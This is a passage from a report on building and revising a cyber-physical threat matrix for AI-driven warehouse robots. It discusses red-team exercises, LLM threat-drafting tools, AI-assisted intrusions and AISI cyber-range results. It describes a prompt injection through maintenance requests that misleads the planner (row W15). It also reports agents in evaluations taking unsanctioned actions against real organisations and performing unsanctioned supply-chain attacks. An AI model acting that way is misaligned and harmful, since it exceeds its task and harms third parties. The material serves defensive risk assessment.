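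Both teams identified the same four losses, but the blue team listed loss of life first, while the red team began with sensitive information and put loss of life third. The hazards they listed mostly matched, although the blue team missed the possibility that a drone becomes uncontrollable. Since hazards don't depend on how engineers build a system, someone who has never seen the design can check this part of an analysis.

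Red proposed 21 attacks. In one, intruders would disguise themselves as friendly forces so that the drones wouldn't report them. It failed because blue had planned machine-readable tags for its own people. In another, red would create ambiguous signals to make a drone leave its route and investigate them, away from the real intrusion. Blue had no defence against this, and the attack succeeded.

Another attack targeted the operator's attention by setting off alerts across the whole swarm. W8 describes a similar attack on the warehouse supervisor. In a swarm, though, each drone may send a reasonable number of alerts while the total overwhelms the one person who receives them, so any limit has to apply to all the alerts the operator receives rather than to each drone separately.

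| Question about the 21 attacks | Result |
|---|---|
| Was it relevant to blue's system? | 20 yes, 1 no |
| Had blue anticipated it? | 10 yes, 11 no |
| Did it succeed? | 3 yes, 7 partly, 11 no |

Blue had not anticipated 11 of the attacks, and only 10 attacks had any success, so at least one unanticipated attack must have failed. A defence can therefore stop an attack that its designers did not think of.

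If red's attacks were a fair sample, blue anticipated about half of the attacks an adversary might try. With only 21 attacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 28% to 68%. The real uncertainty is greater because red chose its attacks deliberately and could have counted variants of one attack separately or together.

This was a single exercise at one institute, and the researchers judged the outcomes mostly without testing the attacks. One proposed attack used printed patterns to hide people from the vision model. They concluded that only a practical test could show whether it would work, but the totals have no category for unknown outcomes.

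A bigger problem is that Walsh and colleagues did not test a rival method, so we can't tell whether a blue team using ATLAS would have anticipated five of the attacks or fifteen. Mbaka and Tuma, by contrast, divided their 22 student teams between two methods. Both the red and blue teams also used versions of STPA-Sec in the study by Walsh and colleagues, so they may have missed the same attacks. The study concludes that STPA-Sec gives red teams a broader view of a system than attacking its AI model alone. This is plausible, since the red team's list included jamming, drained batteries and thin wires in the drones' path, but a red team using another method might have thought of these too.

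### Language models as drafters

A threat model can take people weeks or months, according to Crossman and colleagues, while Auspex drafts one in minutes. They tested Auspex on eight real banking systems, and the expert who had modelled each system by hand reviewed the result. The experts judged 85 of the 246 threats (35%) to be false positives. They changed none of the STRIDE or security-goal labels for seven of the systems, which may mean that the labels were right or that correcting them was too much trouble. Crossman and colleagues did not measure how many threats Auspex missed, because the experts' own models varied too much to serve as a standard.

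For CPSTRIDE, Elleman and colleagues needed ten rounds with Claude Sonnet 4.5, checking and correcting the material each time. Two independent attempts to turn the water plant's diagram into structured data both contained errors. The researchers first blamed the AI model, then found that their own diagram and written specification contradicted each other. Two drafts can therefore agree because they share a mistake in the system model. Elleman and colleagues do not compare the finished matrix with an expert's list, so we don't know what share of threats it misses.

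Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) measured missed threats in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, using two web applications deliberately built with a total of 70 security flaws. Their own tool, which runs on GPT-5, covered 65 of the flaws (93%), and Microsoft's conventional tool covered 39 (56%). Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in an AI customer-support feature.

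The higher figure comes partly from merging two runs of the GPT-5 tool. On the larger application, the runs covered 54 and 52 of the 63 flaws separately, and 58 together. The measure also ignores false entries, so a tool that listed everything imaginable would score well.

Comparisons with experts are less favourable. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of novices and experts. The tools did poorly overall, especially on expert-level threats. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models' output lacked the depth and reliability of experts' work but included plausible threats missing from the reference list. A strict comparison would count these as errors, although they may be the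 missed attacks a team is looking for.

Agreement with experts can also be weak evidence that a matrix has missed nothing. *AegisShield* (Grofsky, 2025) compared more than 8,000 generated threats with 243 from experts and found them similar in meaning. Its tool also matched 85.4% of threats to ATT&CK techniques. But a tool could score well on both measures by rewording common threats.

Language models seem to be worse at scoring threats than at listing them. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine models on industrial assessments of cars whose motors produce force the driver didn't ask for. Engineers rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether people could control it, and these ratings determine a safety class. The best model's macro-F1 for this class was only 0.261 out of 1. Macro-F1 penalises both missed and wrong classifications and gives every class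 equal weight.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning made them more likely to dangerously underrate risk. Of the cases that needed special safety measures, they rated 41.0% as needing none, up from 14.9%. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, a 2026 comparison with human experts, five models also rated cybersecurity risks an average of 1.66 points lower than the experts did.

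Many of these tests used older models, so today's stronger ones may miss less. For now, the warehouse team could reasonably let a model propose rows, but the team should decide on the physical effects and priorities itself. It should also write its own list first, because people who start from a model's draft may check only what is in it. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues, 2025), twelve safety and security specialists tried a small, older model for assessing cybersecurity risks to forestry machines. They similarly wanted to use it as a redundancy check on their own assessments.

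The drafting tool can also be attacked. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and lists among the hazards a tampered system description that steers the analysis. An intruder who could edit the warehouse's description might remove the connection they planned to use, and the model would then produce a matrix that looked complete but left that connection out.

### Replaying past incidents

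A team can work out how a past attack would look in its own system, then check whether a row of the matrix covers it. In the Ukrainian blackout of 2015, attackers operated the control software while staff watched. The warehouse equivalent is an intruder who takes over the supervisor's console, sends robots into an occupied aisle and locks her out. None of the first 13 rows covers this, so the team adds it as W14.

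| Row | Entry point | Controller misled | Physical effect | Attacker knowledge needed | Existing safeguard | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W12 | Obstacle sensors, which report an object that isn't there | Onboard program | A robot brakes hard and its load falls on a person | Low / medium | None | Low |
| W13 | Software update from the planner's supplier | Planner | Robots enter an aisle where somebody is working | High / low | Onboard brake | Low |
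| W14 | Supervisor's console, under an intruder's control | Planner, which accepts the console's commands | Robots enter an occupied aisle and the supervisor can't stop them | Medium / low | Onboard brake | Low |

The test is more demanding if the people or software drawing up the matrix don't know the incident. *GARAGE* (Pi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested language models this way on four published attacks on cars, including one on a Jeep Cherokee. For each attack, the researchers removed the incident from the models' reference material, hid the car's make and model, and asked for attack paths based on the car's architecture. After 320 runs with eight models, they concluded that the models could produce the broad stages of an attack but needed human experts for the technical details. A model may still have recognised a famous attack from its training, so the results could somewhat overstate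 the models' ability.

### Second teams and planted flaws

A second team can find threats that the first one missed and also help estimate how many both missed. If the teams find n₁ and n₂ threats, with m in common, a formula that biologists use to count animals puts the total at

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one team finds 20 threats and the other finds 15, with ten on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain to be found. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every threat is equally easy to find. Two teams that read the same catalogue will overlap more than independent teams would, which makes the estimate too low. The result is therefore safest to treat as a minimum.

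Testing the team on planted flaws, as in the applications that Adamov and colleagues used, avoids having to guess the total number of flaws. Somebody outside the team adds flaws to a copy of the warehouse design and counts how many the team finds. A small test proves little, because even a team with only a 55% chance of finding each flaw would find all five planted flaws about one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that its chance is at least 90%, a team would have to find 29 out of 29, and the result would apply only to flaws like the planted ones.

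### Trials on simulators and equipment

Trials can settle questions that reviewers can't answer on paper, such as whether a printed pattern hides a person from a camera or how long a stop command takes on an overloaded network. The team can repeat dangerous attacks in a simulator without hurting anyone. But a simulator contains only the physics its builders included, so W12 will look harmless if loads can't topple in it. To test that row, the team needs a real robot with a real load, a closed aisle and a dummy in place of the worker.

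Preparing trials takes time. *STAF* (2025), a paper on car security, reports that engineers still turn attack trees (diagrams of the steps towards an attacker's goal) into runnable tests mostly by hand. The warehouse team should therefore start with low-confidence rows that could end in an injury.

A trial can also reveal attacks that nobody listed. If the team overloads the network to test W2 and some robots stop across an exit instead of driving on, the team has found another way to trap people and needs to add a row to the matrix.

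## How growing software capability changes the entries

The specimen matrix rates the cyber knowledge needed for W13, a corrupted update from the planner's supplier, as high. That rating assumes an attacker with the tools available when the team wrote it, so it could become wrong even if the warehouse doesn't change. Attackers' tools, the system's own AI and defenders' tools can each improve, and each improvement affects different columns of the matrix.

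| What improves | Entries that change most | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' tools | Knowledge needed, time needed, number of attempts | Somebody who can't program forges an aisle-status message |
| The system's own AI | Entry points, the actions an attacker can reach, the operator's role | The planner gains permission to open aisles |
| Defenders' tools | Safeguards, detection, confidence | Software reports a change to the sensor settings within seconds |

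The specimen matrix has no columns for time, number of attempts or detection. A team that expects software to improve should add all three.

Better tools can make attackers more expert or let them attack more targets. *Threat Models* (2024), by Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, lists these gains separately for each kind of attacker. More expertise could enable someone technical but not expert to run a whole attack. A criminal group with narrow expertise might gain access to well-protected targets, or use the added scale to send tailored phishing e-mails in bulk.

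More attempts raise the risk even if attackers become no more skilled. Suppose each attempt on the warehouse independently has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds in a year is about 2% with two attempts and about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) with 50.

### A water utility in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder compromised 11 Mexican government organisations and the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the intruder's files. Dragos, an industrial security company, studied more than 350 of them, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes what happened at the utility.

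The intruder got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and had Anthropic's model Claude explore it, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the data it collected. Claude found a server that passes data between the industrial equipment and the office computers. Without being prompted about industrial systems, it identified the server as a gateway to them, rated it a valuable target and found that a single password protected it. It then compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder got into the industrial systems.

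Dragos judges that the models sped up the intrusion and made industrial systems more visible to the intruder, but contributed no new techniques for attacking them. The methods were publicly documented. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program for working inside the network and kept revising it as parts failed, so tools that would usually take days or weeks to develop took hours.

The choice of target may matter more to a threat matrix than the speed. The intruder had not previously aimed to attack industrial equipment and showed no meaningful knowledge of it. As Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* points out, far more attackers know office networks than know industrial ones, and AI can now lead them to the machinery. The warehouse team might have assumed that thieves who want customer records have no interest in robots, and so ignored them. It now has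 a reason to include them. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), from a security information-sharing centre for water utilities, likewise warns members of a larger pool of adversaries and less time to respond.

This is a single case, and the attempt failed at the gateway, so it can't show what the models would have done with access to pumps and valves. Dragos also sells monitoring for industrial networks, which it recommends as part of the remedy. Its judgement about techniques covers real intrusions up to the spring of 2026, and laboratory tests have since gone further.

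### Anthropic's study of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches 13,873 observed actions to techniques in ATT&CK and gives each account a risk score out of 100. An account can receive up to 35 points for the person's intent and skill, up to 35 for the help Anthropic's model could give, and up to 30 for actual or potential harm.

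They add these points instead of multiplying them, unlike the formula for terrorism risk that Cox criticised. If they multiplied, a single zero would hide a worrying case, such as a novice with no bad intentions who accidentally builds a working attack program. However, the total doesn't estimate whether an attack would succeed, so a team shouldn't copy it into a likelihood column.

Most of the accounts used AI to prepare attacks, and 69% used it to develop malware or other capabilities. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move between computers inside a network, but their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, while the median number of techniques stayed at 16.

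Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation. The highest-scoring attacker, whose espionage campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025, used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. The campaign differed from theirs in its orchestration. The attackers had built software around Claude that let it carry out successive stages by itself, while people set the direction and controlled the final data theft. Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration, rather than skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones.

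The conclusion is plausible, but the figures don't fully support it. The correlation shows that skill poorly predicts the rest of Anthropic's own score, and Claude graded that skill from each account's prompts and use of tools. The evidence about orchestration comes mainly from one campaign, and building the software for it presumably took skill too.

The study also can't show what attackers in general do, because it includes only people whom Anthropic caught misusing its models and whose activity it could describe in enough detail. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. About 99% of their observations fall under ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix and the rest under the one for mobile phones, so the study provides almost no evidence about attacks on machinery.

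Even so, a team should no longer assume that an attacker with little knowledge will make a crude attack. Sandia's knowledge ratings leave out expertise from outside the attacker's organisation, so the team could split the column into what the attacker must know and what available tools can supply. For W4, the altered sensor settings, the attacker might need only low knowledge of both kinds if the robot's manual is public and a model can interpret it.

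### Simulated attacks on control systems

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured how far the models get in attacks on simulated networks. One simulation, "Cooling Tower", includes an industrial control system and takes seven steps to complete.

| Models tested | Result on "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|
| The most recent models up to February 2026 | Averages of 1.2 to 1.4 steps out of seven, and never more than three |
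| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |

The first row comes from *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which also tested models on a 32-step attack on a company network. Letting a model process 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 10 million improved performance by up to 59%. This took no extra technical skill from the person running the model, so an attacker can partly replace knowledge with money.

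AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that three of the ten attempts were completed. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The improvement came from a newer version of the same model, so a team that watches only for new model names could miss a similar change. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the models started with network access.

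AISI published a harder test in December 2026, though it involved an office network without industrial equipment. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while an older one always failed. The better model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Automated protection ran on the computers, but no person or AI responded to incidents. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router made the start easier than AISI intended.

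Some of the newest evidence on industrial equipment comes from the consulting firm Booz Allen. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in the firm's isolated laboratory. Starting from a compromised outer defence, the models reached an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They also adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment.

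A lack of industrial knowledge is unlikely to keep attackers away from machinery for long. But causing a particular injury at a working site is harder than moving equipment in a laboratory, because the attacker also has to deal with the site's people and safeguards.

### Warnings from Britain's cybersecurity agency

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Attackers were combining security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC found that this made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, but that they exploited no new weaknesses. Earlier that month, its chief executive had similarly attributed the danger to weaknesses that organisations have "tolerated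 for far too long", as quoted in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

NCSC's *Cyber chief* also forecasts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in the UK within two years. Because attacks can fail, the forecast is a better reason to expect more attempts than to expect a higher chance of success.

These reports agree with Dragos that AI is mainly helping attackers use known weaknesses faster and more often. This makes the warehouse's existing rows more urgent. The team already knows that the planner accepts unsigned status messages (W1), and an attacker is now more likely to find that flaw before the team fixes it.

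Results from the leading models give defenders some warning of what ordinary attackers will soon be able to do. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in cyber tests, and it has since measured narrower gaps. By August 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reported that the ability to break into a weakly defended company network without human help was no longer limited to a few closed models.

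### The arithmetic of a chain

A small improvement at each step can greatly increase the chance that a whole attack succeeds. Suppose an attack has six necessary steps that succeed or fail independently. Its chance of success is the product of the six probabilities. The table compares an attack with six equally hard steps to one in which a single step stays very hard.

| Attack | Before | After | Increase |
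|---|---|---|---|
| All six steps rise from 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6% | 0.8⁶ ≈ 26% | About 17 times |
| Five steps rise from 0.5 to 0.8 and one stays at 0.05 | 0.5⁵ × 0.05 ≈ 0.16% | 0.8⁵ × 0.05 ≈ 1.6% | About 10 times |

When an attack has six equally difficult steps, tools that make each step 1.6 times as likely to succeed make the whole attack almost 17 times as likely to succeed. A team that follows only tests of single skills could therefore underestimate the change. The step whose chance of success stays at 0.05 limits the whole attack's chance to 5%, however easy the other steps become. But the attack's chance of success still rises tenfold, so a bottleneck does not justify leaving a row unchanged.

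AISI's results on "Cooling Tower" follow a similar pattern. If its seven steps were equally hard and had to be completed in order, an average of about 1.3 completed steps would mean a 57% chance of passing each step and a 2% chance of passing all seven. Completing all seven in three of ten attempts would mean about an 84% chance per step. The real steps were not equally hard, so these figures only illustrate how sharply the chance of completing a chain can rise as each step becomes more likely to succeed.

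Capability also improves unevenly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two generations of OpenAI models on attacks against real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category. An attack that depends on one step of that difficulty would gain little from improvements on easier steps.

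### When steps depend on each other

The steps of a real attack are rarely independent, because one careless owner may leave several weaknesses. Suppose half of all warehouses are badly run, with a 0.9 chance of success at each step, and half are well run, with a chance of 0.1. The average for every step is 0.5, which would suggest an overall chance of 1.6%. The true average is

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.27

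or about 27%, almost all of it from the badly run warehouses. A team should therefore estimate the steps for its own site, since industry averages could be badly wrong for it in either direction.

An attacker may also be able to retry a step. If each try has a 5% chance of success, at least one of 20 tries will succeed about 64% of the time, provided the tries are independent. At Monterrey, rerunning the same password list would have achieved nothing if the right password wasn't on it.

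Detection limits the value of retrying. If each failed try has a 20% chance of alerting somebody who ends the attack, the chance of succeeding before that happens is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.21

even with unlimited tries. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that AI attackers' results varied greatly from run to run, which makes retrying worthwhile, but also that they left warning signals when they faced defences. If the defenders act on those signals, early failures can spoil the later steps as well.

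A difficult early step can also hide how easy the later ones are. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the first version tested got stuck in the office-computing part of "Cooling Tower". Its failure therefore revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Similarly, the warehouse team would be wrong to give W4 a low likelihood only because nobody in a trial got far enough to try changing the sensor settings.

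Finally, a bottleneck protects the warehouse only if the attacker can't switch to another route, for example from W1 to W3.

### Physical steps that remain difficult

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 226 sources on advanced AI in critical infrastructure and found that AI can make it easier to move from office systems to industrial ones, but that effective attacks still depend on understanding the process, its safety constraints and the site's engineering. Booz Allen's results suggest that the need for general industrial knowledge will be the first of these barriers to weaken. Barriers that depend on the building, the equipment or somebody's presence should last longer.

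| Step in the warehouse | Why better software helps little | What could make it easier |
|---|---|---|
| Putting up a false sign (W6) | Somebody has to enter the building | A visitor or employee who does it for the attacker |
| Defeating the onboard brake | It works without the network | Remote access to its sensor settings (W4) |
| Making a load fall on a worker (W12) | The result depends on the load, the floor and the robot | The warehouse's own records of fallen loads |
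| Sending a robot into an aisle at the right moment | The attacker can't choose when a worker goes in | Access to the camera images or work schedule |

Everything in the last column except the accomplice comes from the warehouse, so the owner could remove a bottleneck by accident, for example by connecting the brake settings to a maintenance website for convenience.

### When the system's own AI improves

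Suppose the warehouse installs a better planner. The old one used order notes, aisle-status messages and camera images of signs, and could only assign routes. The new one also reads maintenance requests and the robot manufacturer's online manuals, and it can open aisles to people, return aisles to robots and change the robots' speed limits.

The upgrade adds two sources of information and three kinds of action. Any source might influence any action, so the number of combinations the team has to check rises from 3 (3 × 1) to 20 (5 × 4). Many will be harmless, but each new source is a possible entry point, and each new action gives more options to an attacker who already knows how to mislead the planner.

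The supervisor's job also changes from operating the aisles to supervising software that operates them. Before the upgrade, she decided on every opening, perhaps 60 in an eight-hour shift. If the planner now opens aisles 480 times a shift and each opening takes two minutes to check, checking them all would take 16 hours. She can review half of them at most, and only if she does nothing else. Thapa and colleagues list decisions that outpace human approval among the ways people lose effective control.

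The attacker's skill and tools are the same as before, but the matrix needs another row:

| Row | Entry point | Controller misled | Physical effect | Attacker knowledge needed | Existing safeguard | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W15 | Maintenance request containing a false report or a prompt injection | Planner | It returns an aisle to robots while a technician is working there | Low / low | Onboard brake; the supervisor can overrule the planner but can't check every decision | Low |

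Older rows change as well. W3, in which a screen showing false information leads the supervisor to open an aisle with a robot still in it, matters less if she rarely opens aisles herself. But W9, the phone call in a cloned voice, remains a threat as long as she can overrule the planner.

New tools can lead to harm without any attacker. In July 2026, AISI gave AI agents internet access for a cybersecurity challenge and switched off some of their safety filters. Its *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI paused its riskiest tests, then introduced tighter internet controls and live monitoring before resuming most of its testing. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes these changes.

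A replacement model may behave differently from the old one even if it has the same permissions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two of its predecessors. The tests were cybersecurity simulations with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, so the rates can't be applied to a warehouse planner. The results do show that a team shouldn't assume a newer model will stay within its task as reliably as the old one.

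Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", which limits what an AI system can do, what it can connect to and how much damage it can cause. The warehouse could extend its rule for signs to maintenance requests, so that a request could close an aisle to robots but never reopen it. That would block W15 however persuasive the text was. It would also be less convenient, because somebody would have to confirm each time that the technician had left.

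### When defenders' tools improve

Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses in their own systems. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several models to look for faulty settings in a test version of its research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. The NCSC's chief executive also credits AI with helping software companies find and fix flaws faster than ever.

Industrial operators will probably benefit more slowly, because they often have to wait to install an update, while an attacker can use a flaw immediately. Thapa and colleagues add that an attacker can use AI whenever it helps, while a defender must meet requirements for safety, false alarms, record-keeping and human review. At first, better tools may therefore improve the confidence column more than the safeguard column, because the team will learn about flaws it can't yet fix.

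Better detection should help sooner. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites the NCSC as observing in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. But an alert is useful only if somebody can act on it in time. If an attacker can reach the control network in 16 minutes and the warehouse's security contractor takes 30 minutes to respond, the contractor may be too late to prevent an accident. The detection column should therefore give the time needed to notice and stop the attack, next to the time the attacker needs to cause harm.

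Automatic responses are faster but can create hazards. Security software that disconnects any suspicious device might cut off the supervisor's console just as she tries to stop a robot, with the same result as W2. An attacker could also provoke the disconnection. It would be safer for the software to separate the office network from the warehouse floor first, and for the stop command to use a circuit that the software can't disconnect.

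## Revising a matrix: triggers, rules and responsibilities

The warehouse matrix now has 15 rows, and improvements in anyone's software could make any of them wrong. The team needs rules for when to reopen a row and what to do with it. Public catalogues are a good source of these rules because their maintainers publish every change and have already faced most of the difficulties.

### Three releases of ATT&CK

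MITRE updates ATT&CK about twice a year. MITRE's *New threat detection taxonomy in ATT&CK framework* lists version 18 as scheduled for 28 October 2025. MITRE released version 19 on 28 April 2026 and version 20 on 13 October. The industrial matrix changed as follows.

| | Version 18 | Version 19 | Version 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | 83 | 79 | 78 |
| Sub-techniques | 0 | 18 | 26 |
| Attack campaigns | 7 | 8 | 10 |
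| Detection strategies | 83 | 97 | 106 |

In version 18 of ATT&CK, MITRE replaced the detection advice in each technique with separate detection strategies. According to its announcement, MITRE also added three kinds of industrial equipment and began listing the names that different sectors use for the same device.

Version 19 restructured the catalogue. MITRE split the office-network tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth (avoiding detection) and Defense Impairment (breaking the defences). It also created the first industrial sub-techniques by moving nine existing techniques under five new, broader ones. For example, Default Credentials and Hardcoded Credentials both moved under Insecure Credentials. The number of industrial techniques therefore fell from 83 to 79 (83 − 9 + 5 = 79), but the matrix did not lose any content.

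In version 20, MITRE added the AI-related techniques for office networks and the new industrial techniques described earlier. It also added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems and campaigns against US water utilities. A wave of attacks on US water systems had come to light that summer, and Jones (2026) reported in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* that investigators suspected groups linked to Iran.

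MITRE calls an entry "revoked" if another replaces it and "deprecated" if nothing does. It has reversed at least two deprecations. A mobile-phone technique last seen in version 6 returned in version 18, and another last seen in version 11 returned in version 20. A warehouse team should therefore keep its retired rows where it can find them.

### From an attack to its entry

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a combined heat and power plant. According to MITRE's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks* (2026), they used default passwords to reach industrial controllers and then destroyed the files on them. The grid operator lost contact with the affected sites, but electricity generation and heating continued.

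| Event | Date | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 29 December 2025 | – |
| Public report by Poland's computer emergency team | 30 January 2026 | 32 |
| MITRE creates its entry | 22 April 2026 | 82 |
| MITRE releases version 19 | 28 April 2026 | 6 |

The attack date comes from CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, and the report's date comes from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Campaigns : ICS ATT&CK Changelog*. The delay was 120 days, 88 of them after the public report. A warehouse team that read the report in February could have checked its robots for default passwords almost three months before the catalogue prompted it to.

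The Mexican campaign took longer to appear. Gambit Security published its full report on 10 April 2026, according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. Version 19 came out 18 days later without the campaign, which first appeared in version 20, 186 days after the report.

Two campaigns are too few for a reliable average, but the release schedule alone would produce delays of about this length. If MITRE needs c days to prepare an entry and releases a version every 182 days, the entry for a report published at a random time will come out between c and c + 182 days later, or c + 91 on average. If c is 21, the average is 112 days. A smaller release between versions may not shorten the delay, since MITRE's *August 2026 ICS Updates* (2026) lists no changes to industrial techniques.

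The delay matters now because a prolific group has expanded its capabilities, according to *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026), published on 4 December. If MITRE keeps to its schedule, its next full release will come around April 2027. Even then the entry may be incomplete because, according to MITRE's *Campaigns* page, entries include only the techniques in public reports. The team should read incident reports as they appear and use catalogue releases to check what it has missed.

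### Observed, demonstrated or plausible

Some attacks are missing from ATT&CK because nobody has seen a real adversary use them. The rules on MITRE's *Contribute* page exclude hypothetical techniques, "lab-only proofs of concept" and anything seen only when a friendly team tests a system's defences. But in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, MITRE says it also uses public research on new techniques, because adversaries often adopt them quickly. That page doesn't list the industrial matrix among ATT&CK's parts, so it may be out of date, and a team should assume that the stricter rules on the *Contribute* page apply.

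*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports that Claude helped develop attack strategies against controllers that water utilities use. Under the stricter rule, a laboratory result like this would not be enough for a new entry.

ATLAS admits such attacks and labels them. MITRE introduced its three maturity levels in September 2025:

| Level | Evidence required |
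|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique has worked in research |
| Demonstrated | It has worked in a security exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system |
| Realized | An adversary has used it in a real incident |

Users can filter the matrix by these levels, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). ATLAS has also moved to monthly releases and started publishing rapid reports on major incidents. By the formula above, a monthly schedule would cut the average wait for the next release from 91 days to about 15.

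Each level records the best evidence anybody has submitted, so it doesn't belong in any score. The levels are easy to misread as likelihood or difficulty. In the July 2026 release, MITRE rates searching a company's technical blogs as only Feasible, though anybody with a browser can do it. It rates acquiring public AI models and data as Realized, but the narrower entry for acquiring datasets as only Demonstrated.

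A list of observed attacks is short, has evidence for every entry, and excludes clever ideas that no attacker would bother with. It suits office networks, where attacks are common and most damage is reversible. It is much less suitable for machinery, because an attack may kill someone the first time it is observed.

Adding plausible attacks to the matrix gives the team time to prepare, which is valuable when equipment stays in service for a decade. But there are endless plausible attacks, and a matrix with 300 rows will probably get less attention than one with 30.

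The earlier rule for merging catalogues, which keeps any attack that could injure somebody, is a reasonable compromise if the team requires a demonstration or a real case for every other attack. Before spending money, the team should compare how long a fix would take with how much warning it expects. If new brakes take 18 months to buy and fit, and within 10 months ordinary attackers can do what the leading models do, waiting for the first real attack leaves the robots exposed for at least eight months. Changing a password takes an afternoon, so the team gains almost nothing by waiting for better evidence first.

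### Writing down what would change a score

The matrix doesn't record why W13 has a high knowledge rating, so a reader in 2028 couldn't tell whether the team had considered AI tools. Each row therefore needs four more fields: the assumption about what attackers can do, the evidence that would overturn it, a review date and an owner.

| Row | Capability assumption | Evidence that would overturn it | Next review | Owner |
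|---|---|---|---|---|
| W4 | Nobody can change the obstacle sensors' settings remotely | The supplier confirms remote access, or a tester achieves it | Before the next robot update | Robot engineer |
| W6 | An attacker has to enter the building to put up a sign | Somebody finds a way to put text in front of a camera from outside | May 2027 | Site security manager |
| W13 | Only an expert can corrupt the planner's updates | A novice does it with AI tools, in a real case or a realistic trial | May 2027 | IT manager |

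The evidence that triggers a revision has to be specific enough for two people to agree on whether it has arrived. "AI becomes much more capable" is too vague because one person could say it happens every month and another that it has never happened. May is a sensible review date because ATT&CK's spring release should be out by then.

A row's owner has to reopen it when the evidence arrives, but doesn't have to be an expert on it. One manager also needs the authority to hold back a change until the owners have looked at it. If the planner runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier could replace its model without warning, so the contract should require notice first.

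### Changes that reopen rows

Some changes shouldn't wait for the review date.

| Change | Example | Rows to reopen first |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier replaces the planner's language model | W5, W6, W7 and W15, which depend on how it treats text and signs |
| Tools | The planner starts reading customers' e-mails | W5, followed by a search for new entry points |
| Permissions | The planner gains a new command | Every row in which the planner is misled |
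| Staffing | One supervisor covers two floors at night | W3, W8, W9 and W11 |
| Physical equipment | The robots carry heavier loads | W4, W12 and every row that relies on the onboard brake |

The last line is the easiest to overlook, because nobody thinks of a heavier pallet as a security matter. A robot moving at speed v, with a reaction time t and a deceleration a, travels this far before it stops:

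d = vt + v² / 2a

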